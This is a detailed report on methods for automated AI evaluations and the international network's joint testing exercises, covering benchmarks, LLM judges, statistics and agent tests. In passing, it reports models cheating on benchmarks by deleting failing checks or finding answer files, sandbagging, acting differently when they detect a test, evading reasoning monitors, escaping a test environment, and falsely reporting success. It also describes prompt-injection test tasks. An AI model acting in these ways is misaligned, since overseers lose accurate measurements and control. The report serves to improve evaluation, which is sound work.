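Six companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, and those auditors will need a method. The Network of AI safety institutes has the closest thing to a method that several governments share. Its members met researchers and companies in San Diego in December 2025, and two months later they published eight points of agreement and five open questions in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published the practical details in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a 20-page guide for third-party evaluators.

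The eight points are short:

1. Decide what the evaluation is for before developing or running it.
2. Be open about methods, so that others can in principle repeat the work.
3. Fit the model's set-up to the purpose, which may be to find its best performance or its performance in expected use.
4. Check quality in both the design and the results, even when resources are limited.
5. Describe each evaluation separately in the report.
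6. Make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
7. Strengthen validity, for example with uncertainty estimates and realistic test conditions.
8. Consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently in each.

Much of this agreement comes from the United States. NIST opened a draft called AI 800-2 for two months of comment on 30 January 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), NIST said that the eight points published in February reflected many of its own centre's efforts, including that draft. The Network's July guidance refers readers to AI 800-2 at nearly every step. This helps keep the terms consistent, but the two documents are therefore not independent evidence that a method is right.

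The July guidance covers only automated evaluations, in which a program or another AI model grades the answers, and it assumes that the evaluator is using a test someone else has built. The Network chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably run them first. The guidance leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of AI agents, expert assessments, studies of what a model tends to do, and uplift studies. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two teams could follow it exactly, get the same score and disagree about what the score means. NIST wrote AI 800-2 for developers, companies that deploy AI and third-party evaluators, and it includes a section on analysing and reporting results.

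### Defining the question and choosing the tasks

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model is better at hacking than the previous one. "Better at hacking" is too vague to measure. The Network asks evaluators to start with the reason for the test and then define the "measurement construct", the particular ability they want to measure. Here that might be finding known kinds of flaws in small web applications. The evaluator should state what this leaves out, such as attacks on hardware. They should also measure component skills separately, so that a model that misreads the instructions isn't mistaken for one that cannot hack. The definition also limits what the evaluator can claim, because a test of web applications alone doesn't measure hacking in general.

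The Network regards preregistration as best practice, which means that the team documents and approves its experiments, and even a draft of its report, before it starts work with the model. A team that chooses its measure after seeing the scores can nearly always find one that supports the conclusion it prefers.

The evaluator then looks for existing benchmarks. Inspect, the AI Security Institute's free testing software, has a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made evaluations, according to *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. For each candidate, the Network wants evaluators to read some of the questions themselves where they can, and to record whether the benchmark measures the chosen ability directly, measures something related to it, or predicts an outcome they care about. A benchmark cannot separate the leading models if they all score near the top (saturation) or near zero.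 A baseline, such as the score of human professionals on the same tasks, shows whether a score of 10% is strong or weak.

A model may also have seen the questions during training, so a high score may partly reflect memory. Keeping the questions or answers private reduces this risk. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The drawback of private questions is that outsiders cannot check their quality.

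Automation can also distort the choice of tasks. A computer can easily mark a multiple-choice test on software flaws, but it has more trouble judging whether an attack plan would work, so evaluators may test what is easy to mark. The Network addresses this by making the decision to automate a separate step, for which the evaluator gives reasons.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, accepts less direct evidence in some cases. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how developers compare a new model with an older one on tests of mathematics, science and general problem-solving, because those scores tend to rise and fall with ability in specialised fields. The comparison takes little time or money. But a model can improve in one dangerous field while its general scores barely move, and the Forum relies on experts in that field to notice.

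### Whether to start from a model of harm

Some evaluators choose their tasks by working backwards from a risk model, an account of how the ability they are measuring could lead to real-world harm. In February, the Network's members could not agree on whether evaluations should use one. The Frontier Model Forum, which uses the term "threat modeling", treats it as the basis of all testing for severe risks and describes three kinds of assessment that depend on it to different degrees.

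A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one that the developer has already judged safe to release. If the new model is weaker, the developer may not need to go further. A bottleneck assessment needs a more detailed account of the harm. For example, if experts believe that a lack of laboratory skill stops most novices from making a biological weapon, the developer tests whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory procedures. A threat simulation assessment has people attempt a safe imitation of a long stretch of the attack, some with the model and some without, and measures how much the model raises the success rate.

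The argument for starting from a risk model is that a regulator cannot decide what to do from a score alone. A model might answer 90% of the questions in a biology test correctly and still add little danger, if a lack of knowledge was never what held attackers back. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* also recommends that evaluators consider measuring marginal risk, meaning what the model adds to what an attacker could already find through a search engine. Evaluators cannot calculate that without some idea of what the attacker is trying to do.

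There are two serious objections to basing every evaluation on a risk model. First, many evaluations do not measure risk, and a company choosing between two AI models for translation does not need a risk model. Second, the risk model may be wrong. If laboratory skill is not the real obstacle to causing harm, a bottleneck assessment of that skill can be falsely reassuring. A threat simulation relies less on that assumption, but it takes much longer, costs more and still covers only the scenarios that someone has thought of.

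Whether an evaluation starts from a risk model should depend on the decision it will inform. An evaluation that will help determine whether a dangerous model needs more safeguards should start from one, because otherwise no particular score is a reason to act. A general comparison of models doesn't need one. The July guidance partly supports this distinction, since it recommends that evaluators draw on threat models when a benchmark is only indirectly related to what they want to know. Evaluators should also state the risk model separately from the score, so that a reader who rejects their theory of harm can still use their measurement.

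### Setting up the model

A working group on biological evaluations at the nonprofit NTI (2026) usefully treats an evaluation result as the performance of a specified system under a specified procedure. The system includes the model, the instructions it receives, and its settings, tools and safeguards.

The Network lists the settings that evaluators should record. Temperature controls the randomness in the choice of each word, though answers can vary even at a temperature of zero because of how the provider's computers process requests. Reasoning effort controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers, and more effort usually raises both the score and the cost. Evaluators should also state which company ran the model. Two providers can offer models with the same name but different abilities, for instance because one has compressed the weights to save money or limits how much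 text the model can take in.

The evaluator also has to decide whether to test the model with its safeguards on. They should be switched off or bypassed if the government in the example wants to know what a thief could do with a stolen copy of the model, and left on if it wants to know what an ordinary customer could do. Either choice is legitimate, but simple scoring counts a refusal as a failed task, so a report that doesn't say whether the safeguards were on can make a capable model look harmless.

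### Eliciting the model's abilities

Capability elicitation is the hardest step to standardise because it depends on the evaluator's skill and patience. Even closely related documents use different terms for it, and AI 800-2 calls it "performance optimisation". The UK AI Security Institute has argued that developers and evaluators need shared elicitation practices, and has published a checklist as a starting point.

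Evaluators risk tuning the set-up to the particular questions, as a student might by practising on the exam paper. To prevent this, the Network recommends dividing the tasks into three groups with no overlap. The evaluator uses the first group, perhaps two to five tasks, to get a sense of how the model behaves, and about 70–80% of the tasks for tuning. The evaluator holds back the remaining 20–30% until the tuning is finished and calculates the final score from these alone. The Network calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

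The Network and the industry differ somewhat on whether every model should get the same instructions. The Frontier Model Forum lists using the same prompting techniques throughout as good practice when comparing models. The Network insists on identical scoring but is more flexible about instructions, since a prompt that suits a model badly reveals little about what that model can do. Identical prompts favour whichever model they happen to suit, but if evaluators tailor the prompts, the model they worked on hardest has an advantage. A sensible compromise would be to let the wording vary but give each model the same number of rounds of tuning and the same computing budget, and to report both figures.

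The Forum's members also recommend testing several versions of each prompt, because small changes in wording can greatly change a score, and finding out whether a low score reflects inability, refusal or deliberate underperformance. The Network discusses refusals at some length but gives less attention to deliberate underperformance, which is the harder problem because extra prompting may not reveal it.

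### Scoring the answers

When a task has one right answer, a simple program can mark responses. For open-ended answers, evaluators increasingly use another language model as a judge and give it a written marking scheme. The Network advises them to compare the judge's marks with human marks on a representative sample, and to consider using several judges.

A judge's mistakes distort a score most when the model rarely succeeds. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 5% of failed answers and wrongly rejects 10% of successful ones. A model that solves 40% of the tasks will score 39%, which is close enough. But a model that solves 5% will score about 9%, nearly double its true rate, because the judge has so many failures to wrongly accept. Evaluators therefore need people to check most of the apparent successes when testing for dangerous abilities that are just beginning to appear. Another remedy on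 the Network's list, prediction-powered inference, uses a small set of answers graded by people to estimate the judge's error and correct the overall score.

The number of attempts can make an even larger difference. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model has a probability of *p* = 0.1 of solving each task on any one attempt, it scores 10% when it gets one attempt per task. With ten independent attempts, where one success is enough, the same model scores 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If at least six of the ten attempts must succeed, it scores almost zero.

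Which figure matters depends on the situation. For an attacker who can try repeatedly in private and tell when an attack has worked, the success rate is close to the 65%. For an attacker who will be caught after one failure, it is the 10%. A business that wants the model to do a job correctly every time needs the strictest figure. The Network asks evaluators to choose and state a method that reflects what they want to measure, but it does not set a standard number of attempts.

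The formula also assumes that every task is equally hard for the model. A different model might always solve ten of the 100 tasks and never solve the other 90, so it would score 10% whether it had one attempt or ten. An evaluator who publishes the results for each task, not only the average, lets readers tell the two models apart.

### Reading the transcripts

An average score can look normal even when the test has gone wrong, so evaluators should keep full transcripts of what the model received and produced, and read a good number of them. The February points included this check even for teams with little money. The Network suggests concentrating on failures and odd results, and using software to search the rest once people have confirmed that it finds what it should.

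Transcripts can reveal that a model failed because it misunderstood the instructions, used the wrong format or declined to help without saying so. They can also reveal false successes. Models have searched for benchmark answers online, removed the checks they were failing, and found solution files that someone had left in the test environment. NIST's centre has published separate work on this kind of cheating. If a few such cases account for most of a model's successes, the score reflects flaws in the test more than the model's ability.

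The Network recommends starting with small runs and checking that the results broadly match the developer's own figures or other published scores. This is a good way to discover that a provider is running a faulty copy of the model. But an independent evaluator who investigates every result lower than the developer's, and none that agree with it, will gradually reproduce the developer's number. The best protection is a written record of each change, which the Network also asks for, because it lets outsiders see which results prompted the evaluator to look again.

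### Estimating the uncertainty

Both the February points and the July guidance call for uncertainty estimates. The usual 95% interval for a score *p* on *n* tasks is approximately

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, its estimated success rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Two testers who draw different sets of 100 tasks from the same pool could easily report 35% and 45%. If one also allows ten attempts per task and the other allows only one, the gap could be far larger, even though neither has made a mistake. A shared definition therefore has to specify the number of attempts and how to report uncertainty, as well as the tasks.

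Testers can use the same arithmetic to work out how many tasks a test needs. This calculation is called a power analysis, and the Network recommends doing one where possible. For example, to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between a model that solves 40% of tasks and one that solves 50%, a tester needs nearly 400 tasks for each model. Giving both models the same tasks can reduce that number.

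The advice on elicitation also causes a problem for small benchmarks. An evaluator who has only 100 tasks and holds back 25 for the final score will get a much less precise result. Ten successes out of 25 is still 40%, but the interval now runs from about 21% to 59%. The Network acknowledges in a footnote that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the groups matters more. With a benchmark this small, it may be better to tune on a different set of similar tasks and keep all 100 for the score.

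Running each task several times reduces uncertainty only if the model's results vary between attempts. If the model has a 40% chance of solving each task, ten attempts at each of 100 tasks narrow the interval to about 3 points either side. If it always solves 40 tasks and always fails the other 60, repeating them adds no information. The evaluator then knows the model's score on those 100 tasks exactly, but is no more certain how it would do on new tasks of the same kind. NIST's companion document, AI 800-3, calls the first quantity benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy. A government usually wants to know the generalised accuracy, so an interval for the benchmark accuracy will make the evidence look stronger than it is.

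AI 800-3 also proposes using generalised linear mixed models, a statistical technique that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. NIST tested it on 22 frontier models and three common benchmarks, and found that in many cases it measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. The confidence intervals from these methods don't account for errors from a biased judge, weak elicitation or a badly chosen benchmark, so a narrow interval can still be centred on the wrong number.

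### What the Network left open

The AI Security Institute recorded five questions in February that the San Diego discussions had not settled:

- Should evaluations use risk models?
- What should evaluators prioritise when money, people and time are short?
- Which information should they share, and which should they withhold?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should evaluators test whole AI systems, and not just models?

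Three member institutes published answers in July, each in its own name. Canada's addressed disclosure, and Singapore's and France's addressed method. The other members have not adopted these answers as a common position.

#### Testing whole systems

People use a model through a product built around it. A bank's chatbot, for example, combines a model with the bank's documents, filters on inputs and outputs, and perhaps tools for moving money. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that the same weakness takes different forms in a model and in the systems built on it. A model that invents facts may get a historical date wrong. A customer-service system built on it may invent a refund policy, and one with access to accounts may pay out the wrong refund.

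Singapore's method starts with the risks of the particular product. Evaluators ask what the system can do, how each function could fail, which safeguards are in place and what would happen if those failed too. They then build a test environment close to the real one, where they should reach the system as a customer would, with the same filters, memory and tools. The environment has to be isolated so that test payments do not move real money.

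The test cases should come from the system's actual job. An evaluator testing a system that writes medical notes would use summaries of consultations rather than a multiple-choice medical exam. The cases should also cover different kinds of users, including malicious ones, and include more unusual situations where the risk is higher.

Scoring covers both the result and how the system reached it. If a system must follow a fixed procedure, the evaluator can check whether it took each step in order. That would be unfair to a system that is free to choose its own route, so the evaluator should instead check whether it reached the important milestones, such as changing the right file. Singapore also recommends comparing what an agent did with what it claims to have done. An agent that fails to send an email but reports success is much more dangerous than one that reports the failure.

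Evaluations seldom have a natural pass mark. Singapore suggests naming some failures that are unacceptable however well the system does otherwise, then fixing and retesting the system until they stop. For everything else, evaluators can compare the system with its previous version, a person doing the same job, or similar products.

This is sound advice for someone testing one product, but it makes comparison harder. The more closely a test is fitted to one bank's chatbot, the less its results apply to another bank's. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists this as an unsolved problem. The Forum's members had already recommended testing systems as well as models, and doing both is probably the best available answer. The model test gives comparable results, and the system test shows whether they still apply once the product has its own data, tools and filters.

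#### Choosing what to test with limited resources

The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises a recommendation on setting priorities from France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). Before spending anything, evaluators should know what decision their work will inform, who will make it and which results would change what that person does next. They should then run a light test to look for signs that would justify a deeper one, and report the limitations of their work.

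Suppose a ministry will require extra safeguards for any model that solves more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks. If a model solves 21 of 30 tasks in a quick test, it is far above that threshold, and running another 300 tasks would give a more precise number but the same decision. If it solves only 7 of the 30, the result is too close to the threshold to decide, so more testing is worth the money.

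A high score from a quick test is fairly good evidence that a model has the ability being tested, once someone has ruled out cheating and memorised answers. A low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, because evaluators may have spent too little time on elicitation. Quick tests are therefore safer for flagging a concern than for ruling one out, and an evaluator who uses them to clear models should require scores well below the limit.

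Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), writing for the EU's Joint Research Centre, recommend saving the most rigorous and expensive safety tests for models that pass a capability threshold or will operate in high-risk fields. The Forum's progression from comparison to bottleneck to simulation follows the same logic. Knowledge4Policy's *New paper in Science* (2026) announces a *Science* paper by staff of the AI Office and the research centre that also examines how evaluations can give useful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden.

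Nobody has settled the minimum an evaluator should do. The Network says it is still an open question which of its recommendations a poorly funded evaluator should follow first, and whether cheaper versions of an evaluation count as good practice at all. Until it answers, an evaluator can skip most of the July guidance and truthfully say that its resources were limited.

### Agents

When the Network published guidance on question-and-answer tests, its members were already spending much of their effort on agents. The July document doesn't cover, for example, the long attack simulations that AISI runs on new models. The Network says many of the same practices apply, and refers readers to AI 800-2, METR's protocol and academic work for the rest.

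Agents make almost every step harder. The evaluator has to choose a scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its tools and keeps it working through a long task. A poor scaffold can hide most of an agent's ability. The computing budget also matters more, because an agent can use extra time to recover from mistakes. A single task may take hours, so it is expensive to run enough tasks to estimate the success rate precisely. An average success rate also doesn't show how an agent failed. Two agents may each complete 90% of their tasks, but one stops and asks for help on the rest while the other deletes the wrong files.

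In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers pressed NIST on reliability and submitted findings from their own work on agents. The institutes seem to accept that this is the main gap. After meeting in Seoul in July, the Network's members planned further guidance with particular attention to agents, according to the AI Security Institute. The first document came out about seven months after the San Diego meeting. At that pace, several more generations of models would be released before the second.

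### Models that recognise a test

Because some models behave differently when they detect a test, the Network asks evaluators to report any case where a model's reasoning mentions a test, and to discuss how this affects the result. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, and says that measuring this is still a research problem.

The problem is growing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), recorded more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Together these findings weaken the Network's advice, which depends on models revealing what they have noticed.

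Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 5% of ordinary cases but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 60% of tests. The evaluator will measure a rate of 2%, less than half the true figure. Running more test cases will make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer. The error is worst in studies of what a model tends to do, but it also affects capability tests if the model has a reason to hide an ability.

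The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, and realism was already among the February points for other reasons. Evaluators can also compare test results with records of the model's behavior in actual use, where its users permit that. Neither method is available for the most dangerous abilities, because nobody can wait for a real attack to find out whether the test was accurate. For those abilities, an evaluator who sees signs that the model recognizes it is being tested should treat a reassuring score as a lower limit on the risk, not an estimate of it.

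### The safety of the test itself

To find out whether a model can break into computer systems, an evaluator has to let it try. PYMNTS cited reports that OpenAI models had escaped their test environment in 2026 and compromised another company's platform. AISI paused its riskiest evaluations that year and redesigned them.

The July guidance offers little help here, because it excludes agents, which pose most of the danger. It advises evaluators to cut off internet access where the test does not need it and to isolate the environment carefully, mainly to stop models from looking up the answers. An evaluator who follows that advice may keep the score valid without having considered what happens to outsiders if the isolation fails.

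The AI Security Institute's Engineering Playbook, a public guide to the infrastructure behind its evaluations, makes isolation one of five layers. It matches the strength of the containment to the risk of the work, so an agent with hacking tools needs much more containment than a chemistry quiz. Another layer sits between researchers and the companies whose models they use, so that the organisation can audit what passes between them.

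Strong containment conflicts with realism. An agent without internet access cannot show everything it would do online, and a model may more easily recognise an artificial network as a test. Singapore's institute suggests reproducing outside services faithfully inside the isolated environment, which reduces the conflict but costs money and never produces a perfect copy. The Frontier Model Forum tells developers to balance representative conditions against safety, without specifying what the right balance is.

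A common method needs to be more specific about this than any of these documents. At a minimum it could require evaluators to write down, before each test, what the model could reach if containment failed, who will monitor the test and who has the authority to stop it. It should also require them to report an ability as untested when no safe version of the test exists, so that nobody mistakes a missing result for a low score.

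## Checking that different testers reach the same result

Even a detailed written method leaves testers with choices that can change the score, so institutes also need to run the same test on the same model and compare results. The Network has published three joint exercises, and two of its members published another in June 2026.

| | What they tested | Tasks | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
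| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading, general knowledge | US, UK and Singapore |
| Early 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking | Mainly Singapore (languages) and the UK (hacking) |
| July 2025 | Unnamed models working as agents | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking | Mainly Singapore (fraud and leaks); UK, EU and Australia (hacking) |
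| June 2026 | Three agents | Office work, customer service, personal errands | Singapore and South Korea separately |

In the first and last of these, institutes built and ran their own versions of the same test. In the other two, they mostly divided up the work, which let them test more but was a weaker check on whether they would have reached the same results.

### November 2024: one model, three scores

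The US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, in the weeks before the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* explains that the institutes deliberately chose benchmarks that were probably too easy for the best models, because they wanted to learn about testing rather than about Llama.

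On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Singapore's first score was 89.9%, against 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. Singapore had counted nearly three times as many wrong answers as the US, even though both teams had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The three teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. They found that their programs extracted the model's final answer in different ways, and that they had set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. The UK and US scores still differed by 1.6 points, slightly more than their stated margins of error allow.

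The teams' results differed more on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to see whether a model makes things up. Its F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer the model gives. The UK team used basic instructions and no examples, and got 73.3. The Singapore team added four examples and got 77.5. The US team told the model to reason first, gave it detailed instructions and spent longer tuning them, and got 82.7.

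Nobody had made a mistake this time. The British score is closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score is closer to what the model can do with help. The US team had changed several things at once, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered. The institutes found it useful to report the spread of scores across different set-ups, which is more honest than choosing one score.

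Only the US ran the third benchmark, on general knowledge in 14 languages. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. All the worked examples were in English, which may have widened the gap.

### Early 2025: ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which tested whether a model's safeguards work equally well in different languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, copyright and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Singapore ran all the prompts. Another AI model then judged whether each response was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its verdicts.

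Human evaluators judged one model's responses acceptable 85.1% of the time on average and the other's 73.7%. Scores in other languages were mostly a little lower than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 percentage points. On privacy, however, English scored 8 points below the best other language for one model and about 14 points below for the other.

When a model's results differ between two languages, the cause can be the model, the translation or the scorer. The Malay translation changed a request to "forge" someone's handwriting into a request to "copy" it, which sounds less suspicious. One Cantonese prompt tested whether the models would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the annotator was in Canada, where that copyright had expired. Vij and colleagues found that over 80% of the mismatches with English reflected real differences in what the models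 wrote, not differences between human scorers. Some of those mismatches may still come from translation, because a bad translation also changes what a model writes.

The AI judge was less reliable. It disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. These disagreements most often arose when a model gave a warning followed by the harmful information, and the judge treated the warning as sufficient. People were not fully consistent either. Four Korean reviewers disagreed significantly on several responses, and one reviewer sometimes reversed a verdict on a second reading.

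Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves, with the same settings but slightly different computing arrangements. This part of the exercise came closest to a true replication, but the published findings don't show how well their results matched Singapore's.

The UK led a separate strand on hacking, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The members tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, in English and Korean, and on 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark. Using what they had learned in November, they agreed on their prompts at the start and all used Inspect, the British testing software, which saved them a lot of time afterwards. The summary gives no scores for this strand.

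Agreeing on everything beforehand prevents accidents like Singapore's parsing error, but if the common set-up contains a mistake, every tester will repeat it and their results will still match.

### How much agreement is enough

The Network reports how often two scorers disagree as a simple percentage. This can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two testers each label the same 1,000 responses safe or unsafe:

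| | Second tester says safe | Second tester says unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **First tester says safe** | 850 | 50 |
| **First tester says unsafe** | 50 | 50 |

They agree on 900 responses, or 90%, which sounds excellent. But each calls 90% of the responses safe, so they would often agree even if they handed out their labels at random. Both would say "safe" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and "unsafe" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, which makes 82% agreement by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, the correction applied earlier to the White House scorecard, gives

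κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. By the usual convention, 0.44 is only moderate agreement. As the table shows, kappa is no higher because the testers agreed on only 50 of the 150 responses that at least one of them called unsafe, and unsafe responses are the ones a regulator cares about.

The same thing happened in the second exercise. Japan published full counts comparing the AI judge with human annotators on 400 prompts put to each model. For one model, they agreed on whether the response was acceptable in 90% of cases, which gives a kappa of about 0.62. For the other, they agreed in 95% of cases, but kappa was only about 0.52 because unacceptable responses were rarer. The annotators found 30 unacceptable responses from the second model and the judge missed 19 of them, so relying on the judge would have put the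 failure rate at 2.75% instead of 7.5%.

Kappa has weaknesses too. It depends on how common each label is, so kappas from different exercises are hard to compare, and it treats every disagreement alike. In the Japanese counts, the judge never rejected a response that people had accepted, but it did accept some that they had rejected. That makes it fairly useful for finding bad responses and quite unsafe for confirming good ones. Neither kappa nor a percentage would reveal this, so testers should publish the whole table of counts, which is only four numbers.

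### July 2025: agents

Nine members took part in the third exercise, the Network's largest up to then. The US was not among them, though the testers used an American implementation of Cybench. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the US did send a representative to the Vancouver meeting where members discussed the findings. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports both strands of the exercise in full.

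#### Fraud and leaked information

Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools such as email and file search. Some tasks were openly malicious, and the agent passed by refusing. Others were innocent but led the agent to a file or web page with an attacker's hidden instructions, which it had to ignore while finishing the task. The rest were innocent but easy to do unsafely, such as posting a batch of messages when one contained a password.

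The larger agent passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. Seah and colleagues warn against reading much into small gaps, because two percentage points amounts to about three tasks and they ran each combination once.

Some differences between languages were large enough to matter. When South Korea compared its annotations of the same tasks in English and Korean, 50 cases passed only in English and nine passed only in Korean. Both agents refused to impersonate a Kenyan phone company and send a customer a fake link for changing a PIN when asked in English, but did it when asked in Telugu.

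In Canada's tests, the smaller agent leaked less information in Farsi than in English, by 8 points. After looking at the transcripts, the Canadian testers concluded that the agent was less competent in Farsi rather than more careful, and often failed to carry out the attacker's instructions. They expect it to become less safe as its Farsi improves.

Translating the tools also caused problems. If a tester translated a customer's name in the task but not in the simulated database, the agent would search for a name that wasn't there. In Telugu, models sometimes changed names back into English letters, with the same result.

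Since the previous exercise, the institutes had switched from one AI judge to two and moved the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet to avoid influencing the human annotators. The judges still disagreed with the humans on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. The French testers noticed that the instructions asked the judges to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew, and tried leaving that question out.

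Annotators also had to decide questions that the task descriptions left open, such as whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some marked unclear cases as not applicable, while others insisted on a pass or a fail. These choices affected the pass rates in the appendices. For 25 innocent tasks in English, Japan reports a pass rate of 28% for the smaller agent and Australia reports 12%, apparently based on the same responses. Australia attributed its low figure mainly to tasks in which the agent stopped midway or failed to complete a tool call, the sort of case that annotators classify differently.

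#### Hacking

The UK led this strand, and the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms that the EU's regulator ran the tests with the UK and Australia. The three gave two open models, E and F, the 40 Cybench challenges and 79 easier ones from the Intercode benchmark. They started from a common baseline of ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Then each institute changed one setting at a time.

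Most changes made little difference. Adding instructions to reason step by step had no significant effect overall. Removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect either, because the models worked around its absence. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than any setting did.

Chance also affected the results. Model E solved 49% of the Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model F did so on 57%. Two testers who each allowed a single attempt could therefore disagree on about half the tasks even if neither made a mistake. Uncertainty about the overall score fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five is the closest thing in these exercises to a recommended number of attempts.

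Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected one of the models, but the report is inconsistent about which one. In the detailed results, Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. The summary of key findings names Model F instead. The detailed results are more reliable because several separate analyses support them. The two models also had different limits on which words they could choose, so temperature may not fully explain the result.

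The most instructive failures were caused by faults in the test environment. Both models failed all ten attempts at one Intercode task because their isolated test machine could not reach a file they needed, although anyone with a web browser could open it. In another task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts. A second institute using the same environment would have reached the same wrong results.

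The published results give separate figures for each model and setting but not for each institute, so readers cannot tell whether the British, European and Australian teams got the same baseline scores.

### June 2026: two test set-ups for the same tasks

Singapore and South Korea returned to independent testing. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two institutes wrote 12 ordinary tasks together, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival or handling a refund, and then each built its own environment to run them in. An AI model played the user in both, but Korea's agent had to call that user as a tool, whereas Singapore's software passed messages between the user and the agent. The institutes kept such differences to see whether the same weaknesses would appear under different conditions.

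They also dealt with several problems from 2025. Each task had between 5 and 15 yes-or-no criteria, worded as factually as possible. For example, they replaced "No sensitive information was disclosed" with "No API keys were disclosed in any email", so a scorer did not have to decide what counts as sensitive. They scored correctness separately from safety. When an agent never reached the risky step, they marked the safety criterion as not applicable and recorded how often that happened, so an agent like the one in Farsi would no longer look safe just because it was incompetent.

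None of the three agents handled every task both correctly and safely. Agents often finished the task but looked at information they didn't need or sent it to the wrong person. This conclusion is less likely to be due to a quirk of one institute's software because it is based on two separately built set-ups.

### What the exercises changed

The Network's 2026 guidance recommends many practices that would have prevented these disagreements, including recording all settings and comparing AI judges with people. The three institutes suggested preregistration in November 2024, after the maths scores diverged, but it appeared in the guidance as best practice only in July 2026. The guidance does not yet cover the third exercise's lessons about agents.

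The exercises also affected who can do this work. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviews the documented role of every member in the Network's three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, progressed from annotating responses to writing ten fraud tasks and the tools for them, but there is no record of it running a model. Adan and colleagues note that this doesn't prove Kenya couldn't have done so. But a second opinion is useful only if it comes from someone who can repeat the test, and ten members who depend on two or three institutes' computers can supply only two or three independent results.

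### What agreement cannot show

If two institutes get the same score, they have probably run the test properly, but the test may still measure the wrong thing. Evaluators cannot safely let a model try to cause large-scale harm, so they use substitute tasks. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says they need evidence and expert advice to show that a substitute is good. Repeating the substitute in ten countries does not provide that evidence. The institute also thought the science was too new for outside testers to certify a system as safe, and close agreement between testers would not change that.

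Findings about older models can also go out of date. In 2025, doubling the token limit barely helped Models E and F, and Seah and colleagues cautioned that more capable models might behave differently. AISI has since found that raising the computing limit does change what agents can do. A tester who had adopted the 2025 limit as a standard would now underestimate what new models can do. The procedure for finding the right limit is still sound, but testers have to repeat it for each generation of models.

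Among the models in these exercises whose developers are known, most were open, so any institute can download and run them. The most capable models are closed, and their developers control access and can change the model or its safeguards between tests, so two institutes may not be testing exactly the same system.

### Joint British and American tests before release

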